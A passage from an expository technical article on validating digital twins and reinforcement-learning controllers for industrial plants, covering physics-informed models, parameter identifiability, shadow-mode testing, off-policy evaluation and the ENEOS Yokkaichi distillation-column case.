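$C_h$ and $C_c$ are the hot and cold flows, each multiplied by the heat capacity of water. $A$ is the area of the wall, and $U$, the heat-transfer coefficient, measures how easily heat crosses it. Solving for the cold water's outlet temperature gives

$$T_{c,\mathrm{out}} = T_{c,\mathrm{in}} + \frac{T_{h,\mathrm{in}}-T_{c,\mathrm{in}}}{1 + C_c/(UA) + C_c/C_h}$$

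Suppose the hot water enters at 80 °C and the cold at 20 °C, and $UA = C_c$. In the records, the hot flow was always between 50% and 100% of the cold flow. An engineer fits a straight line to the outlet temperatures over that range.

| Hot flow ÷ cold flow | In the records? | Exchanger, °C | Straight line, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | Yes | 40.0 | 40.0 |
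| 3 | No | 45.7 | 60.0 |
| 6 | No | 47.7 | 90.0 |

Within the range of the records, the straight line is wrong by at most half a degree. With six times as much hot water as cold, it predicts an outlet temperature of 90 °C, which is hotter than the hot water itself. Its prediction of 60 °C is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. A controller that had to reach 60 °C would pass its test on the straight-line twin by tripling the hot flow, but the real outlet would stay below 46 °C.

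The physical equation cannot produce this error, even if the engineer has the wrong value of $U$. For any positive $U$, its forecast rises as the hot flow increases, but by less and less, and never exceeds 80 °C.

The equation puts the highest possible outlet temperature at 50 °C, but this limit is less reliable than other parts of the equation because it assumes that each fluid is well mixed. In a long exchanger where the two streams flow in opposite directions, the same $U$ and $A$ would allow about 58 °C.

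### Where the physical laws enter the twin

Engineers can build physical laws into a twin in several ways, which offer different guarantees where the records contain no data.

| Form | How it works | What holds outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-principles simulator | Equations describe the whole process, and engineers look up or fit their parameters | Every balance and limit in the equations |
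| Hybrid model with a learned part inside the equations | A network supplies an unknown quantity, such as a reaction rate | The balances, but not the learned quantity |
| Hybrid model with a learned residual | A network adds a correction to the physical forecast | Nothing, unless engineers limit the correction |
| Hard constraint | The software forces every forecast to satisfy chosen equations | Only the chosen equations |
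| Physics penalty | Training adds a cost for violating the equations at sampled points | Nothing for certain |

A learned residual can undo the benefit of the physics. Suppose the exchanger model is slightly off, and the engineer adds a straight-line correction that rises from 0 to 1 degree across the recorded range. Extended beyond that range, the line gives a correction of 11 degrees when the hot flow is six times the cold flow. A neural network's correction might level off instead, but nothing in the records favors either continuation.

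Engineers who use hard constraints have to choose the right equations. The exchanger's energy balance still holds if $U$ is negative, although heat would then flow from the cold water to the hot, so they must also force $U$ to be positive.

The penalty method, which engineers call a physics-informed neural network, trains a network to minimise

$$\text{error on the records} + W \times \text{average squared violation at the sampled points}$$

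where $W$ sets the weight of the physics. The network can accept a small violation in return for a better fit, and training checks the equations only at the sampled points. Those points need no measurements, so engineers can place some of them outside coverage, where the penalty may still improve the forecasts.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dynamic Process Operations with Limited Physical Knowledge* (2024) found such an improvement in a chemical reactor. The training runs started with reactant concentrations between 2.14 and 2.57 moles per litre, and the extrapolation test used concentrations from 1.71 to 2.14. The networks with a penalty had much lower errors than a plain network in both ranges, and the one with the most physics lost the least accuracy outside the training range. The extrapolation was modest, since the test range was directly below the training range.

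In a harder test, Anantharaman and colleagues simulated an exchanger under automatic control while fouling, the build-up of deposits on the wall, gradually lowered $U$. They compared two models. One used a network only to estimate $U$ and passed the result to an equation solver, which enforced the energy balance exactly. The other used a network trained with a physics penalty to forecast the temperatures. On validation data from the same kind of operation, the penalty model had a lower error, 0.32 compared with 0.50 for the solver model.

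The researchers then swapped the hot and cold streams. The model with the exact balance had an error of 0.12, while the penalty model's error rose to 45.7. An engineer who chose by validation error would have picked the penalty model. A second penalty network, trained from a different random start, had an error of 38.9. Another design, which ranked third of 12 on the validation data, predicted an outlet temperature above that of the hotter inlet.

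The comparison favoured the exact balance, because the researchers had generated the data with the same equations. A real exchanger would not follow them perfectly. But the result shows that a network trained with a physics penalty can still violate the law the penalty was meant to enforce.

### Parameters fitted to the same records

Engineers can look up the heat capacity of water, but they usually have to fit reaction rates and heat-transfer coefficients to plant data. A gap in that data can affect a physical twin too, through these fitted parameters.

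Feedback causes part of the difficulty. Anantharaman and colleagues give the example of a process with gain $G$ (how strongly it responds to a control move) and time constant $\tau$ (how slowly it responds). In open loop, with the controller switched off, an engineer can move the input and determine both. Under a proportional controller with gain $K$, the measurement responds to the setpoint according to

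$$\frac{KG}{\tau s + KG + 1}$$

where $s$ is the variable that control engineers use to describe behaviour at different speeds. $K$ and $G$ appear only as a product, so an engineer who does not know the controller's gain cannot separate them, just as the tank's records could not separate $a$ from $b$. The time constant remains identifiable, and knowing $K$ would settle $G$ too, provided that the setpoint or a disturbance moved enough.

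The same paper also proves that closed-loop records can determine the changing value of $U$ even if the setpoint never moves and the controller's gain is unknown. The proof assumes a proportional controller, known flows and dimensions, and measured inlet and outlet temperatures. This works because the flow and temperature rise of the cold water give the heat that crossed the wall, and dividing that heat by the area and the temperature difference gives $U$. Closed-loop records may therefore be enough to determine the one number missing from a physical model, even when they cannot determine a complete model.

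The records determine only past values of $U$. Suppose fouling halves $U$ after the records end. With six times as much hot water as cold, the twin forecasts 47.7 °C, but the fouled exchanger reaches only 38.9 °C. If the process needs at least 45 °C, the result is a false-safe approval. A controller trained on the same records would also have learned from the clean exchanger, so it would share the twin's blind spot.

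Wastewater treatment is a harder case. In the activated-sludge process, bacteria in aerated tanks remove pollutants from the water. A standard simulation of such a plant, Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1, has 145 state variables and 145 differential equations for a five-chamber reactor and a settling tank, according to *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025). Models of this kind often describe the rate at which bacteria consume a substance by

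$$r = r_{\max}\,\frac{S}{K_S+S}$$

where $S$ is the concentration of the substance, $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible rate, and $K_S$ is the concentration at which the bacteria work at half that rate. The formula has a saturation limit built in, since $r$ can never exceed $r_{\max}$. But records from a plant that works well may not show where the limit lies.

Suppose the ammonium in the tank has always stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 milligrams per litre. In that range, the rates the formula gives with $r_{\max} = 10$ and $K_S = 2$ differ by less than 2.5% from those with $r_{\max} = 20$ and $K_S = 4.2$, which measurement noise could easily hide. If a surge then raises the ammonium to 10 milligrams per litre, the first pair gives a rate of 8.3 and the second a rate of 14.1. If the first pair is correct, a twin calibrated with the second would overestimate by 69% how fast the bacteria could deal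 with the surge.

*Parameter Estimation in Biokinetic Degradation Models in Wastewater Treatment* (2007) already cites several studies of whether measurements can determine the parameters of such growth formulas. *Global Parameter Identification and Uncertainty Quantification of reduced-order ADM1* (2026) estimates both the values of the parameters and their uncertainty for a simplified model of a related process, in which bacteria break down waste without oxygen. For twins, the uncertainty may be the more useful result, because an engineer who knows that both pairs fit can test the controller with each.

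A simpler model would be easier to calibrate, but it might omit what the test needs. *A simple and efficient feedback control strategy for wastewater denitrification* (2017) describes a detailed model, with many parameters, of a filter in which bacteria remove nitrate. According to the paper, this model is necessary for assessing a control strategy but impractical for running one in real time.

### Mechanisms left out of the equations

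A physical twin can also be wrong because its developer left something out. In *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*, Soesanto (2024) built a twin of an industrial plant that separates bitumen, a heavy oil, from sand and water. In the main vessel, bitumen droplets attached to air bubbles rise, and sand sinks. The twin calculates their speeds from Stokes' law, which relates a particle's speed to its size and density, with a correction for crowding. Its predictions that sand will sink and aerated bitumen will rise therefore have a physical basis, even for a mixture that the plant has never processed.

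The equations still needed 25 baseline parameters, including particle sizes and correction factors for the outlet streams. Soesanto chose them so that the simulated layers matched typical industrial densities and compositions, then varied them by 2% and 5% to see which mattered most. Errors in parameters fitted this way may offset each other in normal operation but not under other conditions.

The twin leaves out some mechanisms. Operators add "underwash" water, which cleans the bitumen droplets as they rise and helps release trapped fine particles. Soesanto simplified the calculation by treating this water only as extra dilution water, because the cleaning effect has little influence on the process as a whole. The twin also represents four flotation cells as one.

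These simplifications are sensible for many purposes. But if a new controller changed the underwash flow a lot, the twin could not show whether the bitumen became cleaner or dirtier. More plant data would not help, since the equations have no term for the effect. An engineer can, however, see from the equations that the term is missing, which is much harder with a neural network. Soesanto also used the particle-settling equations to work out why a learned controller tended to choose certain setpoints.

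### Accurate models with the wrong optimum

Errors in a model's learned part can lead to bad decisions even when its physics is correct. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) compared three kinds of model on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. They used each model to search for the most profitable feed rates, gas recycling and reactor temperature, then calculated what the simulated plant would earn at those settings.

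The physical model used the correct form of the rate laws for the plant's two reactions, with nine numbers to fit. The hybrid model kept the mass balances and the gas law but used neural networks for the two rates. The black-box model used a neural network for the whole reactor. For the hybrid and black-box models, the researchers trained 20 versions from different random starts.

With 1% measurement noise, the physical model's settings earned only 1.28% less than the best possible profit, although the researchers had fitted the model to roughly 0.25% of the data available to the networks. The worst hybrid model's settings lost about 30% of the best possible profit, and the worst black-box model's lost more than 50%. Yet the hybrid models' average error on held-out data was about 2% of the mean concentration, and the black-box models' was about 5%. The 20 versions of each type also made closely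 matching forecasts, so comparing those forecasts would not have revealed the losses.

The training data covered the entire region the search could explore, with feed rates varied by up to 30% and temperatures by up to 10%, so this did not test extrapolation. Dake and colleagues note that a real plant would rarely allow such large changes. Outside that region, the hybrid and black-box models would have had even less data to support their predictions.

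The hybrid models failed because different reaction rates can produce almost the same concentrations. When the researchers trained the networks directly on the true rates, the model found the plant's optimum with negligible loss, so the networks could represent the chemistry. But when training continued from that solution using concentrations instead of rates, the model drifted away from it even without measurement noise, so part of the error came from the training method.

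Small errors also matter more when profit margins are thin. At the optimum, profit was 7.4% of revenue, so overestimating revenue by 2% would mean overestimating profit by about 27%.

The result supports building physical structure into the twin, but the winning model had the simulated plant's exact rate laws, which engineers seldom know for a real plant. Dake and colleagues point out that if the assumed structure is incomplete, there may be no parameters that give the plant's true optimum. Their hybrid model is closer to what most projects could build, but its mass balances did not prevent the loss of profit.

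### A colder season at a pilot reactor

*Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (Bøhn, Eidnes and Jonassen, 2024) examines how purely learned models cope with changed conditions at Veas, Norway's largest wastewater plant. The study used data from a pilot reactor where bacteria living on clay pellets turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. The bacteria need carbon for this, which the plant supplies as methanol. The data covered five and a half months at ten-minute intervals. The researchers kept the last fifth for testing. This test data came from February, when the water was about 4 degrees colder on average than in the training data.

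The models estimated the nitrate leaving the reactor from other measurements, without earlier nitrate readings as input. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Model | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.96 | 6.80 |
| Decision trees | 2.67 | 6.17 |
| Recurrent network | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| Linear model | 4.18 | 4.25 |

The two models with the best validation scores had the worst test scores, not much better than the 7.18 from always predicting the training average. The linear model did almost as well in the cold as before. But the recurrent network, which is also nonlinear, had the lowest test error, so simplicity alone does not explain the result.

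Most of this did not show up in a different test, where the models also received recent nitrate readings and forecast up to one hour ahead. All four test errors were then between 0.15 and 0.24. As with the chiller models, recent readings alone can be enough for a low error.

Methanol dosing is a clearer example of what physical knowledge could add. During the last part of the data, a fault stopped the dosing for four hours and the nitrate rose sharply. The model that Bøhn and colleagues examined did not predict the rise, even though the same fault had occurred three times in its training data. They attribute this to the dosing formula, which almost always set the methanol according to the incoming nitrate. *A simple and efficient feedback control strategy for wastewater denitrification* reports that most plants with this type of filter use a similar formula, so their records probably also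 contain few periods when the methanol varied independently of the incoming nitrate. A model with even a crude balance between carbon and nitrate would forecast less nitrate removal when the methanol stops.

Physical laws would have helped less with modelling the loss of clay pellets, which kept floating out of the reactor. The volume of clay fell from 3 cubic metres at the start of the data to 1 cubic metre by the end of February, and nobody measured it in between. A physical twin that assumed a constant volume would have overestimated how much nitrate the bacteria could remove. Adding an estimated volume to the learned models did not improve them much. The researchers expected this because they had based the estimate on only two measurements and some pressure disturbances.

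### Physical symmetry in a data-centre controller

Physical knowledge can also go into the controller. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the fans and water valves that cool two server rooms. They used 15 to 20 months of records from each room, mostly from conventional controllers, and no simulator. By contrast, Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar task in which simulated data was added for conditions that the company's data centres had not yet experienced.

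Zhan and colleagues built two kinds of knowledge into their model. The first is a graph that links each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, so that the model represents which units affect which parts of the room. The second is time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of motion also hold when time runs backwards. The model learns one function, $f$, that predicts the change from the present state to the next, and another, $g$, that predicts the change back. Training penalises any difference between $f$ and $-g$, and the controller is also penalised for actions that make them differ.

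Both additions reduced the model's forecast errors, especially for forecasts several steps ahead. In a test room with 22 servers, the controller trained with the symmetry saved more energy than the one trained without it.

In the commercial data centre, the operator first let the researchers control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in total. It reduced the ratio of air-cooling energy to server energy by 14% to 21%, and no temperature exceeded its safety limit.

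This is strong evidence that a controller trained on narrow records can work on real equipment. It is weaker evidence about how far the symmetry can be trusted outside the conditions those records cover. The symmetry is imposed as a penalty and requires only that the two functions undo each other, so a model in which opening a cold-water valve warmed the room could satisfy it perfectly. The controller was also penalized for departing from recorded moves, and the operator's gradual trial provided a check that did not depend on any model.

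### A physical twin compared with the real plant

At a research factory in Darmstadt, engineers trained a controller on a calibrated physical simulator and then ran it on the real heating network. The network has a gas boiler, heat storage, and two units that generate both heat and electricity. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports that over a two-day validation period, the simulator's totals differed from the measured totals by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas.

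The table compares the learned controller with the factory's existing rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones. The shortfall is how far the stored water fell below its target temperature.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real: rules | Real: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
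| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. There, it did better only on carbon emissions, and by a much smaller margin than in simulation.

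Three days are too few to draw conclusions from a cost difference of 0.3 cents, especially as the experiments started from different storage temperatures. The error in the simulated temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The simulator exactly matched the shortfall of 1.1 °C under the old rule-based controller, but predicted 0.9 °C for the learned controller when the actual shortfall was 3.5 °C. A comparison under the old controller alone would have suggested that the simulator was reliable on this measure.

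The simulator did correctly predict that the learned controller would run stably, leave the second heat-and-power unit switched off, and keep switching the storage between charging and discharging. The controller failed to exploit changing electricity prices, which the paper attributes to the controller's lack of forecasts and the way its reward valued future savings. Those weaknesses were also present in simulation, so they do not explain why the controller's advantage disappeared on the real network.

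The engineers could run this trial without great risk because a fallback returned control to the rules whenever the storage temperature left its permitted range. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* provides the results and 16 months of minute-by-minute heat loads, electricity demand and prices from the factory.

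## Test data that are independent of the records

New test data help only if they differ from the records in a way that could make the plant deviate from the twin's forecast. At Darmstadt, for example, three days on the real network revealed a simulator error that three more months of records under the old controller might not have revealed.

Test data can differ from the records in random noise, in the state of the plant and its surroundings, in the equipment, or in the rule that chooses the control moves. That rule matters most for approving a new controller, because the new controller will change it. The table lists six sources of test data, roughly from least to most independent.

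| Test data | What differs from the records | Gap it can close | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the records | Noise | Overfitting, in part | Everything outside the records |
| Later period under the same controller | Season, wear, raw material | Slow changes in the plant | Moves the old controller never made |
| Another operating regime | Throughput, product grade, setpoints | Some new plant conditions | Most new responses to a given condition |
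| Pilot or sister plant | Equipment, staff, often the controller | Some other ways of running the process | Differences between the two plants |
| Operation on the new controller's advice | The moves that operators accept | The plant's response to those moves | Rejected moves |
| Closed-loop trial | All the moves | The plant's response to the new controller | Conditions that did not occur |

A random split is a weak test even of overfitting, which happens when a model fits the noise in its training data as well as the pattern. If an engineer holds out a random fifth of the minutes, the training data usually include the minutes on either side of each held-out minute, and the plant hardly changes in between.

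A later period is better because the plant may have changed by then. At Veas, colder water in February was enough to reveal flaws in the two models with the best validation scores. But the old controller still chose the moves in the later period, so the tank's weak-valve twin would still pass. Data from another regime would probably include a setpoint change, which would reveal the twin's error.

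Data from a sister plant can help test the twin if people run that plant differently from the first. Suppose a second, identical tank has a controller with a gain of 1.2, and its level falls in one minute from 10 centimetres above target to 3, while the weak-valve twin predicts 4.6. If the second controller also had a gain of 0.8, the second tank would add nothing to the test. Real sister plants also differ in their equipment, so when the twin mispredicts one, the engineer has to work out whether the twin is wrong or the plants differ.

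*NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for controllers trained on records, provides test data with some of this independence. For each data set, it uses four controllers of similar quality, three to record the training data and the fourth to record the test data. A plant could do something similar by holding out all the records from one crew of operators' shifts, instead of a random fifth of the recorded minutes.

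### Shadow mode and operation on advice

In shadow mode, the old controller keeps running the plant while software feeds live measurements to the new one and logs its recommendations. Engineers can see from the log whether the new controller handles a failed sensor, recommends impossible valve positions or recommends actions very different from those experienced operators would choose.

Shadow-mode tests don't measure how the plant would respond to the new controller, because every reading in the log follows a move by the old one. This can make a bad controller look good. Suppose the tank's level is 10 centimetres too high while the controller with a gain of 5.8 runs in shadow mode. The old controller brings the level down to 5 and then 2.5 centimetres too high. The new controller recommends closing the valve by 58 points, then 29, then 14.5, which looks like a firm correction that fades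 as the level recovers. If the new controller had been operating the valve, its first move would have left the level 20 centimetres too low. It would then have signalled the valve to open by 116 points, more than the valve's full travel.

Engineers can see how the plant responds to the controller's recommendations once operators start applying the ones they accept. However, the operators may base their choice on something the historian does not record. In the batch reactor, suppose the new controller always recommends fast feeding, and the operators follow it only when the material smells pure. Every batch in which they follow the advice peaks at 90 °C, within the limit, so the advice looks safe. Once the controller runs alone, half the batches will breach the limit. Engineers may discover this beforehand if they log the rejected recommendations and the operators' reasons.

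### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation needs neither a trial nor, in its basic form, a model of the plant. The basic form is importance sampling, in which engineers give more weight to recorded runs where the old controller happened to act as the new one would. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

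$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{w_1G_1+w_2G_2+\dots+w_MG_M}{M},\qquad w_m=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^m\mid s_t^m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t^m\mid s_t^m)}$$

There are $M$ recorded runs of $T$ steps each, and $G_m$ is the total reward in run $m$. Each step's ratio is the probability that the new controller would make the recorded move, divided by the probability that the old one would. The run's weight, $w_m$, is the product of its $T$ ratios.

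Suppose each run involves one decision, whether to open a bypass. Operators opened it in 20% of runs, and those runs cost 90 on average. The runs with the bypass closed cost 100 on average. The new controller would open it 80% of the time, so runs with an open bypass get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and runs with a closed one get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated average cost is 0.2 × 4 × 90 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 92. This would be the new controller's average cost if the operators had chosen at random.

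The calculation is wrong if an unrecorded cause influenced the choice. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) lists the absence of such causes as a standard assumption of the method. In the batch reactor, operators fed fast in half the batches. To evaluate a controller that always feeds fast, an engineer would give those batches a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0. The estimated average peak is then 0.5 × 2 × 90 = 90 °C, but the true average is 105 °C.

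Long runs are a problem even when the records omit no cause. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and at each step the old controller had an independent 50% chance of making the same move as the new one would. Only about one recorded run in a million ($0.5^{20}$) would match the new controller throughout. A plant that recorded one run per eight-hour shift would take more than 950 years, on average, to record a match. That run would have a weight of about a million, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on it. If the chance of agreement were 95% at each step, 36% of runs would match. The method is therefore more promising when the new controller differs little from the old one.

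Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic, so they always make the same move in the same state. There may then be no overlap between the old and new controllers. In the tank, gains of 0.8 and 5.8 give the same valve position only when the level is exactly at its setpoint. Every recorded run with a deviation therefore gets a weight of zero, and the formula returns zero however the new controller would perform, which would look like a perfect score if every reward were negative.

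Statisticians can cap extreme weights, which introduces bias, or combine the weights with a learned estimate of the reward. Taufiq's estimator for single decisions reduces variance by comparing how often each outcome, rather than each move, would occur under the two policies. But Bloor and colleagues conclude that the usual refinements do not help when the records come from a fixed rule that never made the new move. They add that old records may no longer describe a plant whose equipment has deteriorated.

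It is also difficult to know how likely the old controller was to choose each action. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) obtained more accurate estimates than an earlier benchmark by using the true probabilities instead of inferring them from the data. Online shops can log these probabilities as they go, but nobody can log the probability that a human operator would have opened a valve.

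### Choosing controllers from records alone

Some methods of off-policy evaluation avoid weights. In fitted Q evaluation, engineers train a network $Q$ to estimate the total reward that follows a move if the new controller takes over afterwards. For each recorded step, they adjust the network so that

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\approx r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The last term contains the new controller's next move, $\pi(s_{t+1})$. If the records do not contain that move, the network has to extrapolate, as a fitted twin would.

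*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduces DOPE, a benchmark for comparing such methods. Each task comes with recorded data and 10 to 96 controllers, and the researchers ran every controller at least 1,000 times to measure its true performance. They score each method on the error of its estimates, rank correlation, and regret, which is how far its chosen controller falls short of the best one available.

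One half of DOPE is deliberately favourable. Its data come from agents that were still learning, so they include good and bad moves, and the controllers to be ranked were trained on those same data. Zhang, Paine and colleagues found that learned models ranked controllers well on the nine tasks in this half. In the other half, the data range from random exploration to a small number of human demonstrations, and the controllers were trained separately, so they are less likely to behave like the recorded ones. Fu and colleagues consider this half closer to practical conditions.

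Qin and colleagues made their data resemble a plant's by recording cautious controllers and limiting the number of runs. They then used fitted Q evaluation on each of nine data sets to choose among hundreds of controllers for a simulated walking robot, and scored each choice from 0 (the worst candidate) to 1 (the best).

The average rank correlation was −0.005, so the ranking was no better than random. On average, the method's first choice scored 0.09 and the best of its top five scored 0.33, while a random choice would have scored 0.43. The first choice was worse than the average candidate on all nine data sets. Selection for favourable errors would explain this. More data did not solve the problem, as the first choice scored 0.005 with 9,999 runs recorded under the best of the cautious controllers.

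An engineer who picked a controller at random would usually have done better than one who relied on this evaluation, so an evaluation based on records can be worse than none. But this was one method on one simulated robot, and other methods may do better.

The successor benchmark, NeoRL-2, adds time delays and outside disturbances, and includes tasks based on industrial control and nuclear fusion. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) uses it to compare training methods, and reports that its own method gets the best result on four of seven data sets. The comparison covers how well the trained controllers perform, but does not show whether anyone could have picked the best one from the records.

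Researchers can measure an evaluation method's accuracy only by running the controllers it evaluates. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which presents a newer method, obtained the true values by running ten controllers for each data set in the simulator. A plant cannot do this with untried controllers, so its engineers would not know which method to trust on their own data. Bloor and colleagues call off-policy evaluation underexplored in process engineering. They see substantial potential value in it for plants with years of records, but think it needs more work before engineers can use it robustly.

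### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, took one controller through most of these stages. A distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The column uses waste heat, whose supply varies, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature can upset it. Conventional controllers could not handle these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the new controller, sponsored the article.

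The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. A Yokogawa vice president writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials on a simulator.

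Accounts of the simulator differ. Control Global reports that the team built it "using actual plant data", which could mean a fitted twin. But in their announcement at the time, Yokogawa (2022) and JSR named the simulator as OmegaLand and said they had generated the plant model from the plant's design information. Omega Simulation, the Yokogawa subsidiary that makes OmegaLand, advertises its "rigorous models", which to process engineers normally means detailed physical models. Kamada, the subsidiary's president, cautions in *Recent Trends of Dynamic Simulator Applications and Prospects for OmegaLand* that accuracy depends on how strict the model is.

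The simulator was therefore most likely a first-principles model, perhaps adjusted to plant data. The companies have given no figures for how closely it matched the column. The case supports training on a physical simulator and then testing in stages, but it does not test a fitted twin.

Yokogawa now also offers a different method. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) presents the ENEOS results alongside a diagram of a workflow in which AI software generates a "data-driven simulator" from two years of process history. Such a simulator would be a fitted twin, and the column's good record only weakly supports using one. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant suggested that the algorithm does not depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy. If so, the kind of simulator would matter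 less, but he did not compare controllers trained on accurate and inaccurate simulators.

After training, engineers examined how the controller would have behaved on past operating data, including during upsets. They then checked it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they returned to training. These checks exposed the controller to real sensor noise and upsets, which a simulator can only imitate. Where nobody applied the recommendations, the checks, like any shadow test, could not show how the plant would have responded to them.

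For six months, operators then reviewed the recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the control system, so the real column responded to moves the new controller had chosen. If the simulator had badly misjudged a valve's effect, the level would have moved noticeably more or less than expected.

On 17 January 2022 the controller took over both valves. It ran for 35 days, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Fixed rules limited the controller's moves, and operators could switch it off. The plant's alarms and its interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations, stayed active.

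Even after the six months of advice, the controller moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller. The staff also say that the controller can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. Operators who enter settings by hand may therefore be testing a slower version of the controller than the one that later runs alone.

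The column has run under learned control for more than four years. In the first year, the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). That figure compares the steam used to maintain the liquid level before and after the change, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving. The chiller trials allowed a fairer comparison because two controllers alternated daily.

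It is unclear whether the same controller ran throughout. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, which its engineers had developed using information about the first version's behaviour. If the later account is right, the 35 days and the following years are evidence about two different controllers, and the second was developed using data from a closed-loop trial.

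### What 35 days without a failure prove

Suppose a controller has the same probability $p$ of failing on any day, independently of the other days. The chance of $n$ days without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

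The approximation 3/$n$ gives a 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate. It works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 35 days, the bound is 3/35, or about 8.6% (8.2% without the approximation). The trial therefore could not rule out a failure rate of about once every 12 days.

A full year without a failure lowers the bound to 0.8% per day, and four years lower it to 0.2%. To show that failures occur less than once every ten years, a plant would need about 30 years without one.

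Even these figures are too favourable, because days are not independent. Weather, raw material and the condition of the equipment persist, so a controller that copes on Monday will probably face similar conditions on Tuesday. If conditions changed only once a week, 35 days would count as only five trials, and the bound would be 45% per week. The Yokkaichi trial also took place entirely in winter, so it cannot provide a bound for July, although the following year of operation filled that gap.

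A longer trial is more likely to include rare situations. If a dangerous combination of weather and raw material occurs on average once in two years, a 35-day trial has about a 5% chance of including it, while four years have about an 86% chance. The column's four years of use are therefore much stronger evidence than the original trial. In the sponsored article, an ENEOS manager reports no model-related problems in that time, but the article gives no figure for how often the fixed rules had to block a move. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell how much of the safe operation was due to the controller and how much to the fixed rules.

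### Controllers that disappointed on the real system

If the argument against fitted twins is right, some controllers will pass on such a twin and then run badly on the plant. Published cases come close to this. At the Victoria sugar mill, two successive controllers designed from a model fitted to mill data gave disappointing results in operation, but neither was learned. The plasma controller that drifted had passed on a fitted model, but it ran a fusion experiment, not an industrial plant. At Darmstadt, a learned controller ran an industrial plant, but the simulator was a calibrated physics-based model.

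The Hangzhou mill had the learned controller, the models fitted to plant records and the control-room trial needed to test for the predicted failure. But Wan and colleagues do not compare the motor current and vibration during that trial with the forecasts, so this evidence still includes no clear case of the failure at a process plant. Little can be inferred from this about how often the failure happens, because plants and vendors have few reasons to publish their failures.

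The failure is easy to produce in simulation. Qin and colleagues trained controllers in models fitted to recorded data, choosing the model with the lowest error on the test data. On one running task with 9,999 recorded runs, the existing controller scored 6,027 and the new one scored 170. When they penalised departures from the recorded behaviour, the new controller was safer but scored 5,853, still below the existing one.

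Their results were much better on an industrial benchmark that imitates features of turbines and chemical reactors. Controllers trained without the penalty beat the existing one on seven of nine data sets, though on three of those seven the existing controller was easy to beat because it did worse than random moves. The researchers had also selected the best settings for each training method by running the controllers on the true simulator, which gave them test data that no plant has before a trial.

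## Deliberately disturbing the plant to learn its responses

Engineers can supplement the old controller's records by adding small changes to the control moves and recording how the plant reacts. The changes must be unrelated to anything else happening in the plant, and the simplest way to ensure this is to choose them at random.

In the tank, the old controller always set the valve to $-0.8\,y$, so the records could not separate the valve's effect from the level's own behaviour. Suppose that a computer now adds a random amount $d(k)$ to the valve position each minute:

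$$u(k) = -0.8\,y(k) + d(k)$$

The next level is then

$$y(k+1) = (a - 0.8\,b)\,y(k) + b\,d(k) + e(k)$$

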